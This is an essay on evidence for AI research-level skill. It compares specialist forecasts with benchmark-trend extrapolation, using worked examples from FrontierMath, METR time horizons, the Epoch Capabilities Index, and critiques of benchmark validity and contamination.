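# Expert judgment and benchmark scores as evidence that AI has reached research-level skill

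## What counts as reaching a research-level skill, and how one tells

The usual evidence on whether AI can do research-level mathematics, programming or science is what specialists say and how scores on standard tests rise over time. Specialists can be badly wrong. In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

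Litt had been more careful than those two words suggest. He called the AI gold-medal result at that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, "obviously immensely impressive". He listed what he thought the models still lacked for research, including long-term planning and consistency, and allowed that they might soon overcome some or all of these limits. Read literally, he denied only that a proof was clearly in sight, which may have been right in July 2025. He has since said that things moved faster than he expected, but one can't say by how much because he gave no date or probability at the time.

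### What "research-level" means

Research-level skill is the ability to do work that specialists in a field would accept as a contribution to it. Answering exam questions, however hard, does not meet that standard. Litt pointed out that an Olympiad contestant spends an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years.

By this definition, AI had research-level skill in at least some parts of mathematics by April 2026. That month, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged some AI results comparable to those published in professional journals, though it saw no world-beating breakthrough among them. Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (August 2026) that he used to assume a model able to write one paper worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, could write any such paper. That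 turned out to be false. The models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and superhuman strengths elsewhere, such as knowledge of nearly everything in print, made up for the human skills they lacked. So a specialist can be right that AI does research even when a colleague correctly reports that it is no use on her problems.

How much a result shows about an AI system's skill also depends on who did the work. Quanta Magazine described programs that state a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with hardly any human help, and also long conversations between mathematicians and chatbots that lead to new proof strategies. Both produce research, but only the programs' results are good evidence of what an AI system can do alone. When a person and a system work together, the relevant quantity is uplift, the measured gain in what the person achieves with AI help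 compared with the same work without it.

### Detecting a skill and forecasting it

Detecting a skill means establishing that a system has it now, while forecasting it means saying when some system will have it. People often confuse the two, usually by treating a judgment about today's models as a judgment about next year's.

Detecting a skill requires output and a way to check it. Forecasting one also requires a claim about pace, which is much harder to support. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis on the forecasting site Metaculus was still about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many users there don't keep their forecasts current, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Detection took a day, since Alpöge had written the proof in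 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November.

Few fields have anything like Lean, and even in mathematics one can miss research-level skill by checking only whether an attempt reached its goal. Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a related result. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of those points lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Grading the attempt only on its stated goal would have missed this research result, though the result gave no indication of when the full proof would come.

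### Three things people call expert judgment

An expert forecast is a specialist's prediction, with a date or a probability, of what AI will be able to do. An expert appraisal is a specialist's judgment of something an AI system has produced. A self-estimate is a worker's report of how much AI speeds up their work. Newspapers report all three as "experts say", but accuracy in one is little guarantee of accuracy in another.

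In 2026, Litt told Be Giant that claims about AI mathematics in early 2025 were "dramatically overhyped at the time", but that many of them have since come true. If he is right, the enthusiasts of 2025 overrated the models of the time but predicted their progress rather well, while Litt assessed the models well but expected progress to take longer than it did. How well someone describes current models is therefore a poor guide to how well they forecast, and vice versa.

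Self-estimates can be wrong for a different reason, which is that they depend on a guess. A programmer who reports that AI has doubled her speed is comparing how long her work took with how long she thinks it would have taken without AI. She notices how quickly the code appears but may not count the hour she spends repairing it the next week. A reviewer could correctly judge her code excellent even if her estimate of the time saved was badly wrong. Checking that estimate requires measuring uplift, by having comparable people do comparable work with and without the AI.

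### Scoring a probability forecast

A forecast with a number attached can be marked once the outcome is in. The common method is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached that level in July 2025, so o = 1. The superforecasters' forecast scores (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955, and the specialists'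 scores (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835.

Both scores are very poor, though the specialists' is slightly better. Had AI missed the gold, the superforecasters would have scored about 0.0005 and the specialists about 0.007, putting the superforecasters slightly ahead. We can therefore learn very little from one question. Events that a good forecaster gives a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, and a single surprise may be that one time. Forecasters should be judged on their average score over many questions, preferably ones that don't all depend on the same underlying development.

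Squared error gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or understate their confidence. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. However, the score differs little between very small probabilities. A forecast of 0.1% for the same gold medal would have scored 0.998, only slightly worse than 0.955, even though the forecast probability was 23 times lower.

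None of this applies to "obviously not", which includes no probability, but a bet can imply one. In 2025, Litt bet against AI producing papers of *Annals* quality by 2030 and gave three-to-one odds. The bet made financial sense for him only if he thought the chance was below 25%.

### Benchmarks, and how their scores go bad

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how one well-known programming benchmark is scored. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each an issue that human programmers had already resolved in one of twelve public software projects. The AI system gets the written description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests it must pass. Some of those tests fail on the old code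 and pass once the issue is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken. The system solves a problem only if every test passes, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

A benchmark score also depends on the set-up around the model. The maker of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The research group Epoch AI ran the same test 16 times and got 55% on average, give or take three points. It attributed the gap to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which benchmark reports often omit. That ten-point gap is larger than the six-point rise in the best score on SWE-bench Verified, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the half-year before OpenAI abandoned that benchmark.

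A benchmark trend is the path of the best score over time and its projection into the future. Some trends track a time horizon instead of a percentage. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes half the time (or at another stated rate). A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

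A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the leading systems become indistinguishable. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a benchmark of 400 questions, the index is about 0.86, which the paper classes as high. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the same scores give an index of about 0.47, because smaller gaps are detectable with more questions.

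Of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. The index measures how closely models' scores bunch together, whether they are high or low, so a high index doesn't mean that a benchmark has been solved. Five models stuck at 30% would also produce a high index, which the paper calls stagnation. Where a benchmark is a good test of the skill, models that have acquired the skill will saturate it. This helps someone trying to detect the skill, but it makes it harder to draw a trend because scores stay flat whether or not the models keep improving.

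The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Often the tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the problem description never mentioned. A system that wrote correct code every time might therefore have scored only about 84%, when the record was 80.9%.

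Models passed some of the broken problems partly because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data. Every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. In one case, OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

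How much harm contamination does depends on what the score is used for. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' results on original and reworded questions, since a model that has memorised the answers rather than acquired the skill should do worse on the reworded ones. Models deliberately trained on the test scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after a correction for the difficulty of the rewording itself. Yet the two versions ranked 47 publicly released models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones. If it does, contamination is a small problem for a customer choosing between models but a serious one for anybody who cares about how high the score is or how fast it rises. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues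 that apparent progress on a contaminated benchmark gradually diverges from progress in the skill. It adds that easy questions leak more readily than hard ones written by specialists, so the hardest questions provide most of the trustworthy information.

A benchmark can be fresh, clean and far from saturated and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains that the idea comes from psychological testing, where it was used for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. One part of it is predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts later performance. This is a difficulty when SWE-bench scores are used as evidence of research-level skill, because somebody had already identified, described and solved each problem in the benchmark, and much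 of research consists of finding out which problem to work on.

### Capability thresholds

Some decisions depend on whether an AI has reached a particular level of skill. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said in advance that stronger safeguards must apply. Suppose a company announces that once one of its models can guide a person with no laboratory training through making a dangerous virus, it will restrict the model to vetted users and guard the model's files more heavily against theft. The company still needs a way to tell when a model has crossed that threshold, and different methods may well give different answers. It could give the model a virology exam, ask virologists who have tried the model, or run a trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work with and without the model's help.

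Such a company needs to forecast the skill as well as detect it. Heavy security can take months to build, so a company that waits until it detects the skill will start too late. OpenAI, for example, counts both tracking and forecasting programming ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models.

### Three positions

People who argue about which evidence to trust mostly take one of three positions. Some would extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores and, where single tests saturate, use a combined scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks. Others would ask specialists, because they think only people who do the work can tell a contribution from a good imitation. A third group would count finished work, such as theorems proved or software in use. Epoch AI uses this approach in its benchmark FrontierMath: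 Open Problems, which consists of questions that mathematicians have not yet solved.

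## The case for extrapolating benchmark scores

The idea that a simple line through past scores might forecast better than a specialist comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of making the same forecast, such as whether a prisoner on parole would offend again. Either a trained professional studied the case and formed an overall judgment, or a clerk put a few facts about the case into a formula based on earlier cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the professional.

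Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed nearly a hundred such comparisons in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), came to the same conclusion and offered some reasons for it. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a clinician's answer can shift with tiredness or the last patient seen. Clinicians also seldom find out how their predictions turned out, so they have little chance to learn which facts matter.

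The standard estimate of the effect's size comes from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while professionals did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, neither was clearly better. When accuracy is similar, the formula is still the better choice in practice because it costs almost nothing to use.

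Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning, you would be right to ignore the formula. But according to Dawes, Faust and Meehl, professionals who are allowed to overrule a formula find such exceptions too often, and usually end up less accurate than if they had always followed the formula.

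The 10% figure certainly doesn't carry over to AI. Researchers had derived those formulas from many finished cases and applied them to more cases of the same kind, whereas AI has only one history, and anyone who extrapolates it is going beyond the end of the data. But AI forecasters can still follow the advice to choose a rule in advance, apply it the same way each time and count the misses. Dawes had also argued, in earlier work, that experts are good at choosing what to measure and much worse at combining the measurements. On that view, specialists can contribute a lot to AI forecasting, mostly by choosing what to measure before anyone fits a trend line.

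### Log-odds, and a worked example

A benchmark score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Typically the best score stays near zero for a while, climbs steeply and then flattens out, so a straight line through the raw percentages fits only the middle of the climb and eventually passes 100%. Forecasters therefore convert each score p into log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has about −2.2, 90% has about 2.2, and 99% has about 4.6. The log-odds scale has no ceiling, and a straight line on it becomes an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100% when converted back to percentages.

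On this scale, small gains near the bottom or top count as large steps. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, although the second gain is five times as big in percentage points. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) blamed some of his own low forecasts on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as if it were a rise from 10% to 12%.

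FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, is a good worked example. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Epoch AI gives two figures for the best score a year earlier, 2% and 24%. The higher one includes o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 but did not release until April 2025. Here is the score each starting point implies if log-odds keep rising at the same pace for another nine months.

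| | Starting from 2% | Starting from 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at the end of 2024 | −3.89 | −1.15 |
| Log-odds at the end of 2025 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Rise in one year | 3.52 | 0.78 |
| Projected log-odds, end of September 2026 | 2.26 | 0.21 |
| Projected score, end of September 2026 | 91% | 55% |

Todd reports that the best score by September 2026 was 94%. Epoch AI had revised the benchmark in June, so that score comes from a slightly different test than the earlier ones, and the rise from 91% to 94% is weak evidence of progress. The 39-point rise from 55% to 94% is harder to attribute to a revision.

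Straight lines through the raw percentages, rather than the log-odds, would have reached 70% from the lower starting point and 53% from the higher one. So using log-odds helped, but only if the forecaster had already picked the right starting point.

It wasn't obvious at the time that 2% was the right figure. A forecaster comparing released models had reason to leave o3 out, since the public couldn't use it, but one who wanted the best known result had just as good a reason to include it. The choice can't be settled by arithmetic, so the forecaster has to make the kind of judgment that the formula was supposed to replace.

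The low baseline also makes the projection sensitive to small differences in the starting score, because log-odds change very quickly near zero. If the score at the end of 2024 had been 1%, the same method would have projected 94%, and if it had been 3%, the projection would have been 88%. A few lucky or unlucky answers could make that difference. A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, so the calculation gives no estimate of its error. A forecast at the end of 2025 would have represented the uncertainty better by giving both projections as a range, from 55% to 91%. That range is wide, but even its lower end was well above the score at the time, 40.7%.

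More data helps with the second problem but only partly with the first, because a forecaster with a long series still has to decide where to start the line. Todd describes struggling with this decision in early 2025. AI progress had sped up during 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last or fall back to the older average. He often assumed a pace between the two, but the faster pace continued.

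### How METR measures a time horizon

Even the best trend line through FrontierMath scores is of little use after 94%, because few problems are left to solve. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, avoids this problem by measuring progress in hours of human work, which have no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

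The study began with 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. The longest are projects of eight hours or more, such as making a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster.

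Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then made timed attempts at most of the tasks. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each AI system attempted every task about eight times. Longer tasks are harder for AI as well as for people, so the success rate falls as t grows, and METR fits a curve to the fall:

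probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability, so under this formula the log-odds of success plotted against the logarithm of task length form a straight line, and β sets its steepness. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. At a typical ratio of five, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of twelve-minute tasks. Because the curve is symmetrical, it would also succeed on 20% of five-hour tasks.

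A 50% time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though people often misread it as the time the system can work unattended. A system that succeeds at a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The chance of success also varies between tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

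The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The line Kwa and colleagues fitted has a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. The data showed no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve, before it levels off, looks just like an exponential. If someone who expects a ceiling fitted an S-curve instead, tiny changes in the data would therefore move the estimated ceiling enormously.

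### Choosing a doubling time

In March 2025 the best model METR had measured, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about one hour. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon twenty months later, in November 2026, should be

2^(20/d) hours

Extrapolating from a time horizon of about one hour in March 2025 gives a horizon in November 2026 of about 7 hours if it doubles every seven months, or 32 hours if it doubles every four. Both rates were reasonable choices, since METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave seven months as the long-run doubling time and added that it might have shortened to four months in 2024. METR's new measurements, published in November 2026 and described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went up to 27 hours, which implies a doubling about every 4.2 months since March 2025.

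The comparison is imperfect because the 27 hours come from a new and harder set of tasks. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing set, so it needed a new one. Changing the tasks can shift estimates substantially. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and its estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. But 27 hours is nearly four times the 7 hours projected by the seven-month line, so a 55% error in the November figure would not explain the gap.

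The four-month rate may look good only because the outcome is now known. A fairer test is to see which of the rates METR had published before the outcome a forecaster would have chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update, put the doubling time at 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The leading model in that update was Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Projecting that horizon forward by a year at each rate gives these results.

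| Data used for the line | Doubling time | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

The measured 27 hours lie between the first two. Here the most recent trend did worst, whereas the steepest line came closest for FrontierMath, so there is no simple rule such as "always trust the latest trend". The starting value was also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Still, extrapolating any of the three lines would have predicted that the horizon would grow at least threefold in a year, and it grew about fivefold.

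Supporters of the method can fairly reply that the growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the growth rate hardly changes. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (November 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. He could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which might also change the doubling time.

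A factor of 2.3 has only a modest effect on forecast dates. It amounts to 1.2 doublings, which is about five months of progress at the four-month rate and a little over eight at the seven-month rate. Even a tenfold error in every horizon would shift the predicted dates by only about 13 or 23 months at those rates. Probably the strongest technical argument for extrapolation is that, when growth is exponential, even a large error in measuring how good models are has only a modest effect on the predicted date at which they reach a given level.

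### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

METR's method requires people to do the tasks first, which gets expensive when tasks take days. In the January 2026 set, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, avoids this expense by estimating the benchmarks' difficulty from AI models' scores.

The method comes from educational testing. Suppose two pupils sit different exams, and one scores 80% and the other 60%. Those scores alone don't show which pupil is better. But if a third pupil sat both exams and scored 90% on the first and 50% on the second, the second exam is evidently harder, and the pupil who scored 60% on it is probably the stronger of the two. With enough pupils who have sat more than one exam, it is possible to compare pupils who have no exam in common. The index treats models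 as pupils and benchmarks as exams, so it can compare an old model with a new one even though the old model's tests have long since saturated.

Epoch AI gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. If they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, which tests machine learning on unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

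The Cs, Ds and αs are all unknown at the start, so a computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores close to either end give little information about a model's ability.

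Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

so that if capability rises in a straight line over time, the log-odds on every benchmark do too. This is the assumption behind the FrontierMath projections, and Ho and colleagues could check it, because they gave their program no information about when anyone had released a model. The capability of the leading models nevertheless rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. An equal step on the scale need not be an equal step in usefulness, but at least the straightness wasn't built in through the dates.

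The index also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that its capability scores account for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Converted into time horizons, their trend is a doubling every four to five months. The two methods point to similar rates, which is somewhat reassuring because one measures difficulty by how long tasks take people and the other infers it from AI scores. However, both rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

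The index assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is untrue but assumed for simplicity. Claude models, for instance, did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. A forecaster interested in one skill therefore has to check that it has improved as fast as the index.

### Who extrapolates, and the claim about lead time

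METR and Epoch AI produce most of the trend lines in common use. The AI Futures Project, the team that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on them to forecast much more capable systems. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes the graph's popularity, the Project calls METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher has in turn used a simplified version of the Project's model to publish a forecast of when AI will do nearly all AI research.

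Not all of these groups assume that the trend will hold. Ho and colleagues call their own projection naive, because it ignores whatever is driving the trend. Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning was sensible, since developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power that they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and a share can't keep growing rapidly forever. But in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. The slowdown may yet come in 2027. So far, though, departing from the formula for this good reason would have made the forecast worse, which is the danger that Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about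 in their discussion of "broken legs".

Extrapolators say the practical benefit of their method is early warning, since a trend can show that a skill is coming before there is any work for a specialist to judge. Specialists can make forecasts too, but a forecast from a published trend has the advantage that outsiders can redo the calculation and see within months whether it is going wrong. Kwa and colleagues argue that benchmarks that can forecast abilities are part of the foundation for managing AI's risks responsibly.

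Suppose a developer has promised stronger security for any model with a time horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours, and the security takes a year to build. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in that year, so the developer has to start when the best model reaches about 17 hours. If they double every seven months, they grow about 3.3-fold, and the developer can wait until about 51 hours. With the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, the developer is already late under the first assumption and has about six months to spare under the second.

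In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach the 167-hour mark between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolating from 27 hours at the two rates now gives September 2027 and June 2028.

Extrapolating benchmark scores gives lead time only for skills that somebody is measuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can therefore train models on huge numbers of attempts. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A biologist therefore can't assume that a doubling time measured in software also applies to AI skill at laboratory work.

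## The case for asking people who do the work

A biologist who wants to know whether AI is any good at laboratory work doesn't have to wait for a benchmark. She can ask colleagues who have tried it at the bench. Some people think such testimony should count for more than test scores, and their argument has four steps:

1. A benchmark can include only tasks that somebody can specify in advance and grade by a fixed rule.
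2. Research also consists of choosing questions, building theories and judging what matters.
3. An AI system can become good at the gradable tasks without becoming good at the rest.
4. Specialists can recognise the rest when they see it.

If all four are true, scores could rise for years while research ability stood still, and specialists would be the first to know.

### What a test can grade

Most benchmarks are further from real work than they need to be. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% relied on exact matching, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the stored one. Only 53.4% of the articles introducing these benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model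 evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report a good score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

Nobody has a perfect measure of reasoning, so psychologists usually compare imperfect tests with one another. Two tests of reasoning should rank people in a similar order and agree less closely with a test of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 53 AI models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they dropped as saturated or too sensitive to formatting. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. In a smaller comparison, sharing a scoring format (such as multiple choice or free answers graded by another AI model) predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did.

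This is a problem for anyone who wants to measure reasoning separately from knowledge. It is less of a problem for people who extrapolate a combined index, because they already assume that most benchmarks reflect one general ability, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that such an ability may explain their result. But Desai and colleagues left out every benchmark that needs human graders or more than a single exchange with the model, so their data can't show whether the general ability includes what a researcher needs.

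The limit to gradable tasks also excludes less than it used to. In an interview with Epoch AI, recorded while it was preparing FrontierMath: Open Problems, Daniel Litt said that nearly any mathematical construction could in principle come with a machine-verifiable proof. In practice, Epoch AI needed problems whose answers an ordinary program could check, and Litt knew areas of algebraic geometry that contain no such problems. Programs also can't yet check whether a theorem was worth proving.

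### METR's graph and its critics

The most thorough public argument about what an AI test measures concerns METR's time horizons. Nathan Witkin, writing in Transformer, objected that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs. A computer scores them all, none involves working with others, and a single mistake has serious consequences in few of them. METR had rated the tasks for "messiness", meaning their resemblance to difficult real work, and no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the 30% figure is out of date, but Witkin's objection doesn't depend on it.

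In a note that METR published in January 2026, one of the graph's main authors replied to critics and accepted much of their criticism. Time horizons differ between kinds of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. The author also admitted being puzzled by SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs. OpenAI found that models did no worse on the higher-paid jobs, although these presumably take people longer.

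Witkin's most serious criticism was of the human timings. METR paid its testers by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed, but most would still have earned more by working slowly. The testers were also unfamiliar with the code. On problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the hired testers. If the human times are too long, METR has also overestimated the AI time horizons.

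METR argues that such an error hardly affects the growth rate. Witkin replies that it does if the error is larger for long tasks, and that it probably is, because expertise saves more time on them. That would slow the growth, but only to a limited extent. If experts were ten times faster than METR's testers on tasks at the level of o3 and no faster on tasks at the level of GPT-2, there would be 3.3 fewer doublings between those models, out of nearly twelve. Horizons would still have grown exponentially, but with a doubling time of about nine and a half months instead of about seven. The note concedes, however, that with so few human timings for the longer tasks, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

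Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models made their progress in 2025. METR has since added more, but by February 2026 those were also too easy for the leading models. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026) that adding or removing one task might change the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March 2026, METR corrected a single modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%. The main author advises taking the published error bars literally and ignoring small differences between models.

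None of these criticisms addresses whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount every time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the curve instead, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

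By METR's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise fell on the flat part of the curve, so METR's graph probably makes the progress look more impressive than it was. The leading models have since been on the steeper part, where each doubling requires more progress, yet their horizons have doubled faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian's correction changes how much progress a given step on the graph represents, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

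### "How much better" and "how fast"

Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian list among the graph's critics, made a more general argument in August 2026. He thinks no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, on which equal steps always stand for equal amounts. Celsius is an interval scale because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that AI scores are like exam marks, which don't have this property. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who gets 4, but it makes no sense to call her 50% better. In his view, AI scores put models in roughly the right order but don't measure the distances between them, so there is no definite answer to how much better one model is than another or how fast models are improving.

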